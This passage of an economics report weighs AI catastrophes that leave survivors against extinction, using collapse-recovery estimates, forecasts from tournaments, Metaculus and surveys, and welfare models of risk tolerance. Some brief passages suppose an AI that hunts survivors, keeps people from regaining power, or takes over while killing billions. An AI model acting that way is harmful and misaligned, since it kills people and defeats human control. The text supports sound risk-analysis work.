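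The model doesn't include disasters that kill only part of humanity, but its formula can be used to compare one with extinction. Let X be humanity's total welfare without a disaster. If εX is 1, a certain loss of a tenth of X is as bad as a 6.1% chance of losing all of it. If εX is 3, the equivalent chance is 1.8%. Nobody has measured ε for decisions about extinction, so these figures show only that modest-looking changes in risk aversion can greatly change the comparison.

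### What people choose

Most people in surveys don't show catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion, and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. Rheinberger's study of road accidents implies a power of 0.84, which would make killing a tenth of humanity about 45% worse than a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

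Taking that figure seriously would be a mistake, because the study concerned accidents that killed between one and six people a year. Most of the other studies involved fewer than 1,000 people, and all the choices were hypothetical. Answers also depend on wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a certain 400 deaths among 600 people and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. When they described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, compared with 28% when they described the same outcomes as lives saved. The type of danger may matter too, because one of the three studies that found catastrophe aversion asked about nuclear accidents.

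In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people a version of Parfit's question in which the catastrophe killed 80% of humanity instead of 99%. As Parfit had expected, most saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and the 80% loss than between the 80% loss and extinction. But most changed their view when told that humanity would have a very long and very good future if it avoided extinction. They may have first answered as they did because they weren't thinking much about the future, rather than because they had a settled view that it doesn't matter.

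### Equal risks, equal weight

The main objection to catastrophe aversion is that it can make everyone less safe. With εX at 1, the risk-averse planner would rather let a disaster kill a random tenth of humanity than accept a 7% chance of extinction. Each person then faces a 10% chance of death instead of 7%. Anyone who cared only about their own survival would choose the extinction risk, so the planner would be overruling them. Bommier and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may lead to policies that don't maximise individuals' expected welfare, and don't claim it is better than the standard one.

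Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose that under one policy a particular person will certainly die and another will certainly live, while under a second each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The second is fairer, but it brings a one-in-four chance that both die, so a catastrophe-averse planner prefers the first. In one study that Rheinberger and Treich review, 52 of 53 participants chose to divide a scarce serum equally among 100 islanders, even though giving half of them more protection would have made the number of deaths slightly more predictable.

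Dying together can even be better than dying separately. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is the same however they divide up, but if they fly together and crash, almost nobody will be left to grieve. By the same reasoning, extinction would spare people the grief that follows the death of a tenth of humanity.

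Rheinberger and Treich contrast this family with the US President and Vice President, who travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Humanity resembles the family if only people now alive count. It resembles the two leaders if future generations also count, because those generations will exist only if somebody survives. But the formula for regrowth already includes the loss of those generations, so a planner who has counted them at a low discount rate needs some further reason to add an extra penalty for everyone dying at once.

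## How bad is a collapse from which humanity recovers?

Parfit set extinction apart from other disasters because survivors of even a terrible war could rebuild. How bad a collapse is therefore depends on what happens afterwards, which a single damage figure, such as a 50% fall in consumption, leaves out. The fall might reverse within a few generations, growth might resume from the lower level without ever making up the loss, or the collapse might lead to lasting stagnation or extinction.

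To see how much this matters, take Jones's utility function with γ = 2, normal growth of 2% a year, and a disaster that halves everyone's consumption but kills nobody. As a share of the cost of immediate extinction, it costs:

| What happens after consumption halves | Effective discount rate of 2% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to its old path after a century | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| It never catches up, but growth resumes | 7.7% | 0.7% |
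| It never grows again | 23% | 28% |
| It grows from the lower level for a century, then everyone dies | 22% | 92% |

The first two rows are almost the same because, as long as people survive and growth resumes, growth repairs most of the harm whether or not consumption returns to its old path. After a century, people in the economy that never catches up would still consume 3.7 times as much as people do today, and Jones's function gives little value to consumption beyond that.

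In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh instead separates extinction from disasters followed by a rebound. He says that a catastrophe that permanently prevented recovery could belong with extinction. In the table, though, permanent stagnation at half of today's consumption is only about a quarter as bad as extinction. It becomes equally bad at a seventh of average US consumption, where Jones's utility reaches zero. Leigh also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who measures the value of the future as the area under a curve that might keep rising for a very long time. If that future would have held vastly more people, stagnation loses nearly all of its value, and Leigh's grouping makes sense.

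### The cost of waiting

Now consider a much worse collapse, in which a whole century of welfare disappears, as if nobody were alive, before humanity returns to its old path. If d is the effective discount rate and T is the length of the delay in years, the delay costs this fraction of what extinction would cost:

D = 1 − e^(−dT)

With d at 2%, losing a century costs about 86% as much as extinction. With d at 0.1%, it costs about 10%.

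Recovery isn't certain, so let q be its probability and P the loss if it never happens, again as a share of the cost of extinction. The expected cost of the collapse is

q × D + (1 − q) × P

If failing to recover is as bad as extinction, P is 1, and a collapse that takes a century to reverse costs:

| Chance of no recovery | d = 2% | d = 0.1% | d = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 10% | 1% |
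| 1% | 87% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 87% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 88% | 19% | 11% |

At Jones's 2% discount rate, whether humanity recovers makes little difference, because the planner heavily discounts everything after the first century. At 0.1%, a 10% chance of no recovery accounts for more than half of the total cost. At 0.01%, even a 1% chance adds as much to the cost as the lost century.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the probability of recovery is a poor measure of safety on its own. If there were an 8% risk of a collapse with a 99% chance of recovery, and a separate 2% risk of one with a 50% chance, humanity would recover from 89% of collapses on average. A policy that prevented all of the milder collapses would make the world safer but lower that figure to 50%.

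### Would enough people survive?

Like Vermeer, Luisa Rodriguez thinks the species could continue from very few survivors. Rodriguez, who studied collapse for the Forethought Foundation, estimates the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, if the sexes are reasonably balanced. She thinks extinction within a generation is fairly unlikely even if a catastrophe kills 99.99% of people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

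Part of her reasoning is that scattered groups would face different dangers. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they all did would be about one in 3,000. Rodriguez acknowledges that this calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance of something killing every group, such as an AI hunting survivors, extinction would be at least 5% likely however many groups there were.

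She also expects leftover supplies to last between a year and a decade, giving people time to learn to farm and fish. Without survival skills, even well-equipped groups can die. The Franklin Expedition's more than 100 explorers died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But the world has at least a billion subsistence farmers, many of whom already know how to feed themselves.

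### How long would rebuilding take?

Florian Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to an industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. At a discount rate of 0.1%, losing 5,000 years of welfare is 99% as bad as extinction. At 0.01%, it is 39% as bad. Recovery that slow has little value except to an extremely patient planner, although people would presumably have some welfare during the recovery.

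Jehn's estimate adds up the lengths of three stages. For the first, the move to settled farming, he uses a study of radiocarbon dates from the past 30,000 years, which treats the amount of dated material as a proxy for population. Most of the declines it found lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000. Populations that had suffered more declines recovered faster, so a civilization that has been through few may recover more slowly. For the second stage, historical data from 23 regions suggest that early farming societies take about 2,500 years to become complex pre-industrial states. The third stage, industrialisation, took roughly 500 years.

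These figures describe how long each stage takes once it has begun. Jehn points out that people existed for about 200,000 years before any civilization appeared, so a suitable climate may matter more than the typical pace. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, before spreading elsewhere, and nobody can tell from a single case whether Britain was lucky.

In a later draft on technological stagnation, Rodriguez starts from a guess that the conditions for an industrial revolution arise about 10,000 years after farming begins. She then estimates how much what survivors inherited would speed things up:

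| What survivors inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, minus depleted natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and scientific values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these together gives a speed-up of 3 to 90 times, so recovery takes between 100 and 3,700 years. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the part Rodriguez calls "very speculative". Without that row, the range would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years, and recovery could take longer than development did the first time.

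The case for inherited knowledge is stronger. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. Survivors could also copy or reuse what they found, such as precision screws, which originally took two or three centuries to perfect. But Europeans lost the ability to build in concrete and did not regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Books also teach practical skills badly, and a small population tends to lose skills because few pupils surpass their teachers.

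### Fuel, metals and the odds of recovery

Survivors would have less coal, oil and ore within easy reach than the first industrial societies did. Rodriguez doubts that this would prevent recovery. In 2018, a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice what Britain produced in 1850. Charcoal could replace some coal, and survivors could salvage plenty of refined metal from ruined cities. She is less confident that enough would remain after several collapses.

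The philosopher William MacAskill gives at least a 95% chance of recovery from one such catastrophe with today's resources, but less than 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. The forum essay *fruit picking as an existential risk* quotes both figures from the notes to his book *What We Owe the Future*. At a discount rate of 0.1%, this drop of more than five percentage points in the chance of recovery loses at least half as much value as a century's delay.

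Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%. Her calculations assume that only extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, can prevent recovery, so they leave out another disaster caused by people. For the annual risk of natural extinction, she uses work by Ord and two colleagues, who inferred from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that it is probably below one in 870,000. If she instead uses their upper bound based on *Homo sapiens* alone, one in 14,000, the chance of recovery in her pessimistic scenario falls to between 32% and 93%.

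All of this is weak evidence, and its sources overlap. Rodriguez drew heavily on the work of Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, and on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who has since written a chapter on collapse and recovery. MacAskill advised her on the project. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. Yet she calls the stagnation draft rough and expects parts of it to be substantially wrong. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

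Simulations don't fill the gap. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for 1,000 years each. In seven of them, civilization collapses in every run. The results usually depend most on how fast society uses up its resources and what share of them it gets back after a collapse. The amount of technology that survives could hardly have mattered, because technology doesn't affect resources or the chance of collapse in the equations. Every collapsed civilization also restarts after a set delay, which rules out permanent failure. Blanco and colleagues say that they assumed the recovery values rather than taking them from observation.

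### If the AI is still running

Most of this work is about collapses caused by pandemics or nuclear war. Those disasters come to an end, but an AI system that caused a collapse might still be operating while people tried to rebuild.

Suppose rebuilding takes a century, and each year the AI has a 0.5% chance of ending the attempt for good. Humanity then has a 61% chance of recovering. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the expected loss from the collapse rises from 10% of the loss from extinction to about 45%. If the AI tried to stop people from regaining power, their chance of recovery would be much lower, even if they still had books and scrap metal to rebuild with.

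Switching off the original system might not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the dangerous activity may involve several systems, and that people or other software may already have acted on what the first one produced. Essential services might also depend on the original system, in which case survivors would have to choose between keeping a dangerous system and losing what was left of their electricity or water. The Sienickis recommend keeping independent backups and human expertise, and warn that recovery plans may depend on the same infrastructure they are meant to replace.

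If the AI had stopped for good, the collapse would look more like the ones Rodriguez studied, except that people who had long relied on machines might have fewer skills to pass on. Safe AI systems that survived could teach the missing skills, as long as somebody could still power and repair the computers.

### Facing the same danger twice

A civilization that recovers must pass through its dangerous technologies again, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of a return to 1924 illustrated. *fruit picking as an existential risk* adds that each attempt may take longer, because earlier civilizations have used up the best resources. If r is the yearly risk of collapse, N is the number of years the dangerous period lasts the first time, and each collapse multiplies that period by f, then the kth civilization gets through with probability

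(1 − r)^(N × f^(k−1))

In the essay's most optimistic case, r is 0.1% and N is 120 years, counted from 1945. About 40 years remain, so today's civilization has a 96% chance of success. The cost of a collapse is the fall in that chance, as a share of the 96% that extinction would destroy:

| How much longer the second attempt takes (f) | Chance that it succeeds | Cost relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|
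| No longer | 89% | 8% |
| 1.4 times | 84% | 12% |
| 4 times | 62% | 36% |
| 16 times | 15% | 84% |

The first row applies the essay's formula to a world without depletion. Even then, the collapse causes a loss, because survivors must repeat 80 dangerous years. The essay gives no good evidence for f, and it gets 120 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to build a Mars colony. It also defines success as spreading to other stars, and the calculated losses leave out any third attempt. Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that leftover materials could make the second attempt as easy as the first. The essay responds that much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years, so the materials would mostly help people who rebuilt quickly.

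Survivors of an AI disaster might decide never to build AI again. Rodriguez doubts that they would give up technology in general, since every group would have to agree and enforcing a worldwide ban would take advanced technology. Giving up AI alone would be easier, because people could keep tractors and antibiotics. But the ban would have to hold as long as anyone could break it, and developers are good at finding substitutes. After governments banned lasers that blind people permanently, developers made ones that blind them temporarily.

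If survivors do build AI again, the collapse has only postponed the risk. Suppose each attempt has an 80% chance of going well, a 15% chance of causing a collapse and a 5% chance of causing extinction. Even if humanity always recovers and tries again with the same odds, its chance of eventually going extinct is 5/85, or about 6%. Even a planner who didn't discount the future would count that risk as a loss.

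The odds of collapse would probably be different on a second attempt, because the first collapse is evidence about how dangerous AI is. In a discussion below the essay, its author asks whether building safe AI once would be strong evidence that a later civilization would manage it too. The same reasoning applies to failure. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and the chance that it causes a collapse is 50% if it is hard and 2% if it is easy. The risk on the first attempt is then 26%. After a collapse, the probability that AI is hard to control rises to 96%, and the risk on the second attempt is 48% unless the survivors do something differently.

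A recovering world might also do worse in ways that don't cause another collapse. A comment on the forum post *irrecoverable collapse* raises the possibility that it would be more prone to global totalitarianism, or would build AI with worse values than people would have given it before the collapse.

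## What do forecasters say about the size of an AI catastrophe?

There are no past AI disasters to count, so economists who model disasters of different sizes have to take the probabilities from people's judgement. Most published judgements are a single p(doom), which can refer to extinction alone or, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, also to the collapse of civilization. But a few projects have asked about more than one size of disaster, and economists can turn the answers into a rough severity distribution.

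### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

The organisers asked separately about catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. For disasters caused by AI before 2100, the median forecasts were:

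| Group | AI kills more than 10% of people | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought a catastrophe caused by AI was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction caused by AI eight times as likely. The relative gap was smaller for disasters from any cause. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert across all fields gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for superforecasters.

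Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Part of the disagreement may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk unusually seriously.

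These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the forecasters stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the same groups answered both questions, so the numbers are still useful for fitting a distribution.

### Newer forecasts

The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026, using the same 10% threshold. The panel considered two scenarios. In one, progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI catastrophe:

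| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The second row implies a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. A model with a constant rate of catastrophes, like Martin and Pindyck's, would therefore put too much of the risk in the second half of the century.

Averaging the two rows would require a probability for each scenario. In the panel's earlier work, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. As a comment on *Introducing LEAP* points out, this isn't the probability that progress will be rapid, and the institute corrected its report to make this clear.

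The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. There are no forecasts for death tolls between 50 and about 800 million. The institute's published highlights don't include an extinction forecast either, so they don't show how much of the 10% is extinction.

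The forecasting site Metaculus has a question near the top of the range. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), users give a 35% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period. In June 2026, users also gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be caused by an AI failure, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying the first two numbers gives an 8.8% chance of an AI catastrophe. Multiplying all three gives a 2.6% chance of one that kills nearly everyone.

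The 30% forecast has been very unstable. Tamay first put the question to Metaculus users in 2019, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, and in about October 2024 their median answer was 68%. It fell to 57% by December, with a range of 24% to 88%, and to 30% by November 2025. No AI catastrophe had happened in the meantime to provide evidence of how deadly they are. The number of forecasters had grown from 226 to 309, so some of the change may reflect who was answering.

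### Surveys that join different outcomes

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023, with 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Its 5% figure, often cited as the chance of extinction, is for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance of extinction, or a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of a future in which everyone lives comfortably under an AI they can't remove. An economist therefore can't treat the whole 5% as the chance that everyone dies. The survey also has no matching question about AI killing a tenth of humanity.

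The wording also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about the same outcome but specified that it came from people being unable to control advanced AI. The median rose from 5% to 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

More recent surveys have similar problems. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" by 2100. That question also combines two outcomes, and most respondents already worked on preventing them.

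A survey of 272 experts in late 2025 came closer to asking for a full distribution. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a "catastrophic" outcome, the top level. Economists still can't use the answers to measure ψ, the share of people killed, because they don't show how many deaths the experts had in mind. Under the definitions that MIT FutureTech published, "catastrophic" covers everything from a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, to an existential threat. It also includes a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

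### Fitting a severity distribution

With one forecast for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity and another for extinction, the fit takes three steps. The first forecast includes extinction, so dividing the second by it gives a, the share of such catastrophes that kill everyone. For the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, a is 3/12, or 25%. That share of the distribution goes at 100% deaths. The remaining 75% goes somewhere between 10% and 100%, and the modeller has to choose its shape. If m is the average share of people killed in this middle range, the average severity of all the catastrophes is

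a + (1 − a) × m

The simplest shape spreads the middle evenly, so that killing 80% to 90% of people is as likely as killing 10% to 20%. Then m is 55%. Alternatively, larger disasters could be rarer, as they are with wars and natural disasters. A power law with a tail exponent of 1, cut off at 100%, has the density

1 / (9ψ²)

for ψ between 0.1 and 1. More than half of the mid-sized catastrophes then kill less than 20% of people. The average is

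m = ∫ ψ × 1/(9ψ²) dψ = (ln 10)/9

or about 26%. The results for the tournament and for Metaculus, where the top category is a loss of 95% or more, are:

| Forecasters | AI kills a tenth or more | Share of these that kill everyone, or nearly everyone | Average severity, even spread | Average severity, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 25% | 66% | 44% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 18% | 63% | 39% |
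| Metaculus, autumn 2024 | 11% | 68% | 85% | 76% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 8.8% | 30% | 67% | 48% |

The experts and superforecasters disagree by a factor of almost six about how likely a catastrophe is, but their forecasts imply nearly the same average severity. That average depends much more on the assumed distribution of severity among catastrophes short of extinction. For either group, replacing the even spread with the power law lowers the average by more than 20 percentage points. A power law with an exponent of 2, which would also be consistent with some data on wars, would lower m, the average for catastrophes short of extinction, to 18% and the experts' overall average to 39%.

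Multiplying the probability of catastrophe by its average severity gives expected deaths. For the AI experts, these are 8% of humanity with the even spread and 5.3% with the power law. For the superforecasters, they are 1.3% and 0.8%. Catastrophes that leave survivors account for 43% to 62% of the experts' expected deaths and 54% to 72% of the superforecasters', and a model with only an extinction term would leave these deaths out. Someone who thinks a middle outcome is implausible for the reasons Levin gives therefore disagrees with both groups.

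*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also offers limited evidence on how the probability of an AI catastrophe varies with its size. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. When asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the sceptics gave 1%.

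Dividing each group's first number by its second gives 62.5% for the concerned and 12% for the sceptics. In the distributions fitted to the AI experts' forecasts, extinction makes up 43% of catastrophes that kill more than 60% of people with the even spread and 82% with the power law, so the concerned group falls between the two. For the superforecasters the figures are 33% and 75%, both well above the sceptics' 12%. The sceptics seem to think that a disaster which killed most people would very probably leave some alive. If so, both distributions put too little weight on disasters that kill most people but not everyone.

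This check is rough because the questions don't match. In that study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, a population below one million for a million years, or world output below $1 trillion a year for as long. A takeover in which AIs killed billions but left a few hundred million people living in a productive economy wouldn't count. The 60% question also didn't specify AI as the cause.

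### How far to trust the fit

The medians in the fit come from separate questions, and they may not describe the beliefs of any actual person. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| Forecaster | AI kills a tenth or more | AI causes extinction | Share that kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 0.9% | 50% |

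Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives 9%, although the median forecaster thinks half of these catastrophes would kill everyone. Calculating the ratio for each forecaster before taking the median avoids this mismatch. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026 for a different ratio, the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI. The median expert's answer was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Doing the same for extinction would give a much better estimate of a.

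Medians also don't reflect how high the most worried forecasters' estimates are. A planner who used Jones's one-time-risk model and trusted all forecasters equally would need the mean instead. In the example above, the mean forecasts are 10.3% and 3.7%, so *a* is about 35%.

Errors in small probabilities affect the extinction forecast most, because it is the smaller of the two. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Such effects can be large. When the institute surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning.

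Superforecasters are more used to thinking about probabilities, but their answers raise similar doubts. They gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance of extinction, so only 1% of catastrophes would kill everyone, compared with 18% for the period to 2100. They may have thought that early AI systems would be less able to kill everyone. Or they may have used one in a million to mean little more than "no". In a separate survey, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225% instead of 0.38%, which would reduce the share from 18% to 11%.

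The forecasts also define their categories differently. A disaster that killed 96% of people, leaving more than 300 million alive, would be in the Metaculus question's top category but the tournament's middle one. The distinction hardly changes expected deaths, but it matters a great deal to a planner who cares about future generations. A takeover in which most of the deaths came after 2100 might also not count under either of the tournament's questions because of their time limits.

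A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* notes that different people answer each Metaculus question, so multiplying the answers combines the views of different groups. Several catastrophes could also happen before 2100, but the chain of questions allows for only one. In an older example of how badly such forecasts can fit together, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found that one set of Metaculus questions implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of the population by 2100, but only 3.66% using the site's other way of pooling the same forecasts.

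Nobody can check these forecasts against what happened. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to score them, and some Metaculus users joked about betting low for that reason. The tournament tried to address this by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers. That encourages careful thought about other people's opinions, but forecasters who all make the same mistake can still score well.

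The next best test is whether people who forecast the near future well also agree about the far future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked at the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The experts' better results on AI are only a weak reason to trust them on extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

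### Writing scenarios and pricing them

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues think forecasters should consider much more specific events. Most prediction markets use vague prompts, such as whether a terrorist attack will occur in Paris before a certain date. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to price a detailed story instead.

They take as their model an exercise that the US government already runs under its terrorism insurance programme. The government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium, and the wind carries the contamination about ten kilometres north-east. Insurers then had to estimate the cost of damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical care. No such attack has happened, but an insurer knows which buildings and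 employees it covers in that part of the city, so it can make a reasonable estimate.

For AI, an agency would write a scenario and underwriters would price it, taking account of any real incidents. The agency would use their prices to revise its overall risk estimate, publish both the scenario and the estimate, and then write another scenario. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers before the system shuts down.

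Each story should include a point at which a different decision, by a person or a machine, would have prevented the disaster. Unlike a p(doom), this would help a government see which safeguards are worth paying for. Carpenter and colleagues also want the writers and underwriters to work independently of each other. That seems wise, since people who have just invented a vivid disaster may believe it too readily.

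Turning scenarios into a severity distribution is harder than it looks. The probability of a bomb at one street corner on one Tuesday morning is practically zero, so an underwriter has to treat that scenario as representative of many similar attacks and decide how many. An agency could add up separate teams' estimates of the risks from cyberattacks, pathogens and weapons, but an AI takeover might involve all three, so the total could count the same disaster several times.

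The method is most promising for disasters that kill between 50 people and a tenth of humanity, a range that current forecasts leave empty. Underwriters know a lot about how damage to a port or power grid spreads through an economy. They have no such experience of disasters that kill billions, and insurers have no reason to price extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim. Even with good scenarios for smaller disasters, a modeller would have to rely on forecasters for the share of the distribution at extinction.

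## Does tolerance for AI risk rise or fall when lesser catastrophes are counted?

Tolerance can rise or fall, depending on whether the lesser catastrophes add to the risk of extinction or replace part of it. Someone who learns that AI might also cause smaller disasters, with the probability of extinction unchanged, should tolerate less extinction risk. If they instead learn that most of the catastrophes they had already counted would leave survivors, they should tolerate a higher probability of catastrophe.

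Jones's one-time-risk model is simple enough to show both effects. He never extended it to disasters with survivors, so the cutoffs below for those disasters are new calculations.

### Adding survivors to the gamble

With γ = 2, welfare per person in Jones's model is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the planner accepts up to a 4.9% chance of extinction. The model can be extended with a third outcome, in which AI causes a disaster that immediately kills a share ψ of the population. This happens with probability q. The survivors still have growth of 10% a year. The birth rate doesn't change, so the population stays a share ψ below its old path forever.

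Welfare after such a disaster is (1 − ψ) × 341.7, and extinction still adds nothing. Expected welfare with AI is therefore

(1 − δ − q) × 341.7 + q × (1 − ψ) × 341.7 = (1 − δ − qψ) × 341.7

The planner uses AI if this exceeds 325, which means

δ + qψ < 4.9%

The left side is expected deaths as a share of the population, and nothing else about the severity distribution matters. A 4% chance of extinction, a 16% chance of losing a quarter of humanity and a 40% chance of losing a tenth all give expected deaths of 4%, so the planner would accept any of them. If several kinds of disaster are possible, each adds its own qψ to the left side.

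### Three comparisons

Suppose first that AI carries a 4% risk of extinction and a separate 8% chance of killing a quarter of humanity. The planner would accept the extinction risk alone, since it is below her limit of 4.9%. But the smaller disaster adds two percentage points of expected deaths, for a total of 6%, so she declines AI. With the smaller disaster included, the highest extinction risk she would accept is 2.9%. Adding disasters to an unchanged extinction risk can only lower the tolerated extinction risk, because it adds harm and no benefit.

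The second comparison starts from the probability of any catastrophe, and asks how many of those catastrophes kill everyone. If a fifth are extinctions and the rest kill a quarter of humanity, the average catastrophe kills

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%

of people. The cutoff for any catastrophe is then 4.9% divided by 0.4, or 12.2%. A fifth of that, 2.4%, is extinction risk. So the planner accepts a catastrophe two and a half times as readily as when every catastrophe was an extinction, but the extinction risk she accepts has halved. Both statements describe the same decision, and either could make a headline.

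This comparison applies when p(doom) is defined broadly. Suppose a forecaster's 10% covers every catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If the planner treated all of it as extinction, she would reject AI. With the severities in the example, expected deaths are 4% of humanity, and she would accept AI.

Finally, the distribution of deaths can change while expected deaths stay the same. For example, a planner might face a 16% chance that a quarter of humanity dies instead of a 4% risk of extinction. Her decision doesn't change, because the rule depends only on expected deaths. This case is therefore a useful baseline for testing whether other assumptions make more frequent, smaller disasters better or worse than an extinction risk with the same expected deaths.

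### When survivors lose too

The analysis so far optimistically assumes that survivors keep all the benefits of AI. A disaster that killed a quarter of humanity would probably damage the economy, and might lead people to shut down the technology that caused it.

Suppose it permanently halves survivors' consumption. With γ = 2, this doubles their shortfall from the welfare of infinite wealth, which is 350. If AI growth continues, the shortfall rises from 8.3 to 16.7, and each survivor loses only 2.4% of her welfare. Rapid growth makes up the lost ground in about seven years. If growth instead returns to 2%, the shortfall is 50. Welfare falls to 300, a loss of 12.2%. (It is a coincidence that these two percentages match the cutoffs above.)

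If L is the share of welfare that each survivor loses, the disaster's total cost as a share of the cost of extinction is

ψ + (1 − ψ) × L

A disaster that kills a quarter of people, halves the others' consumption and ends the AI boom has a severity of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.122, or 34%. The average severity of all catastrophes in the example rises from 40% to 47%. The cutoff for the risk of any catastrophe falls from 12.2% to 10.3%, and the extinction risk within it falls from 2.4% to 2.1%.

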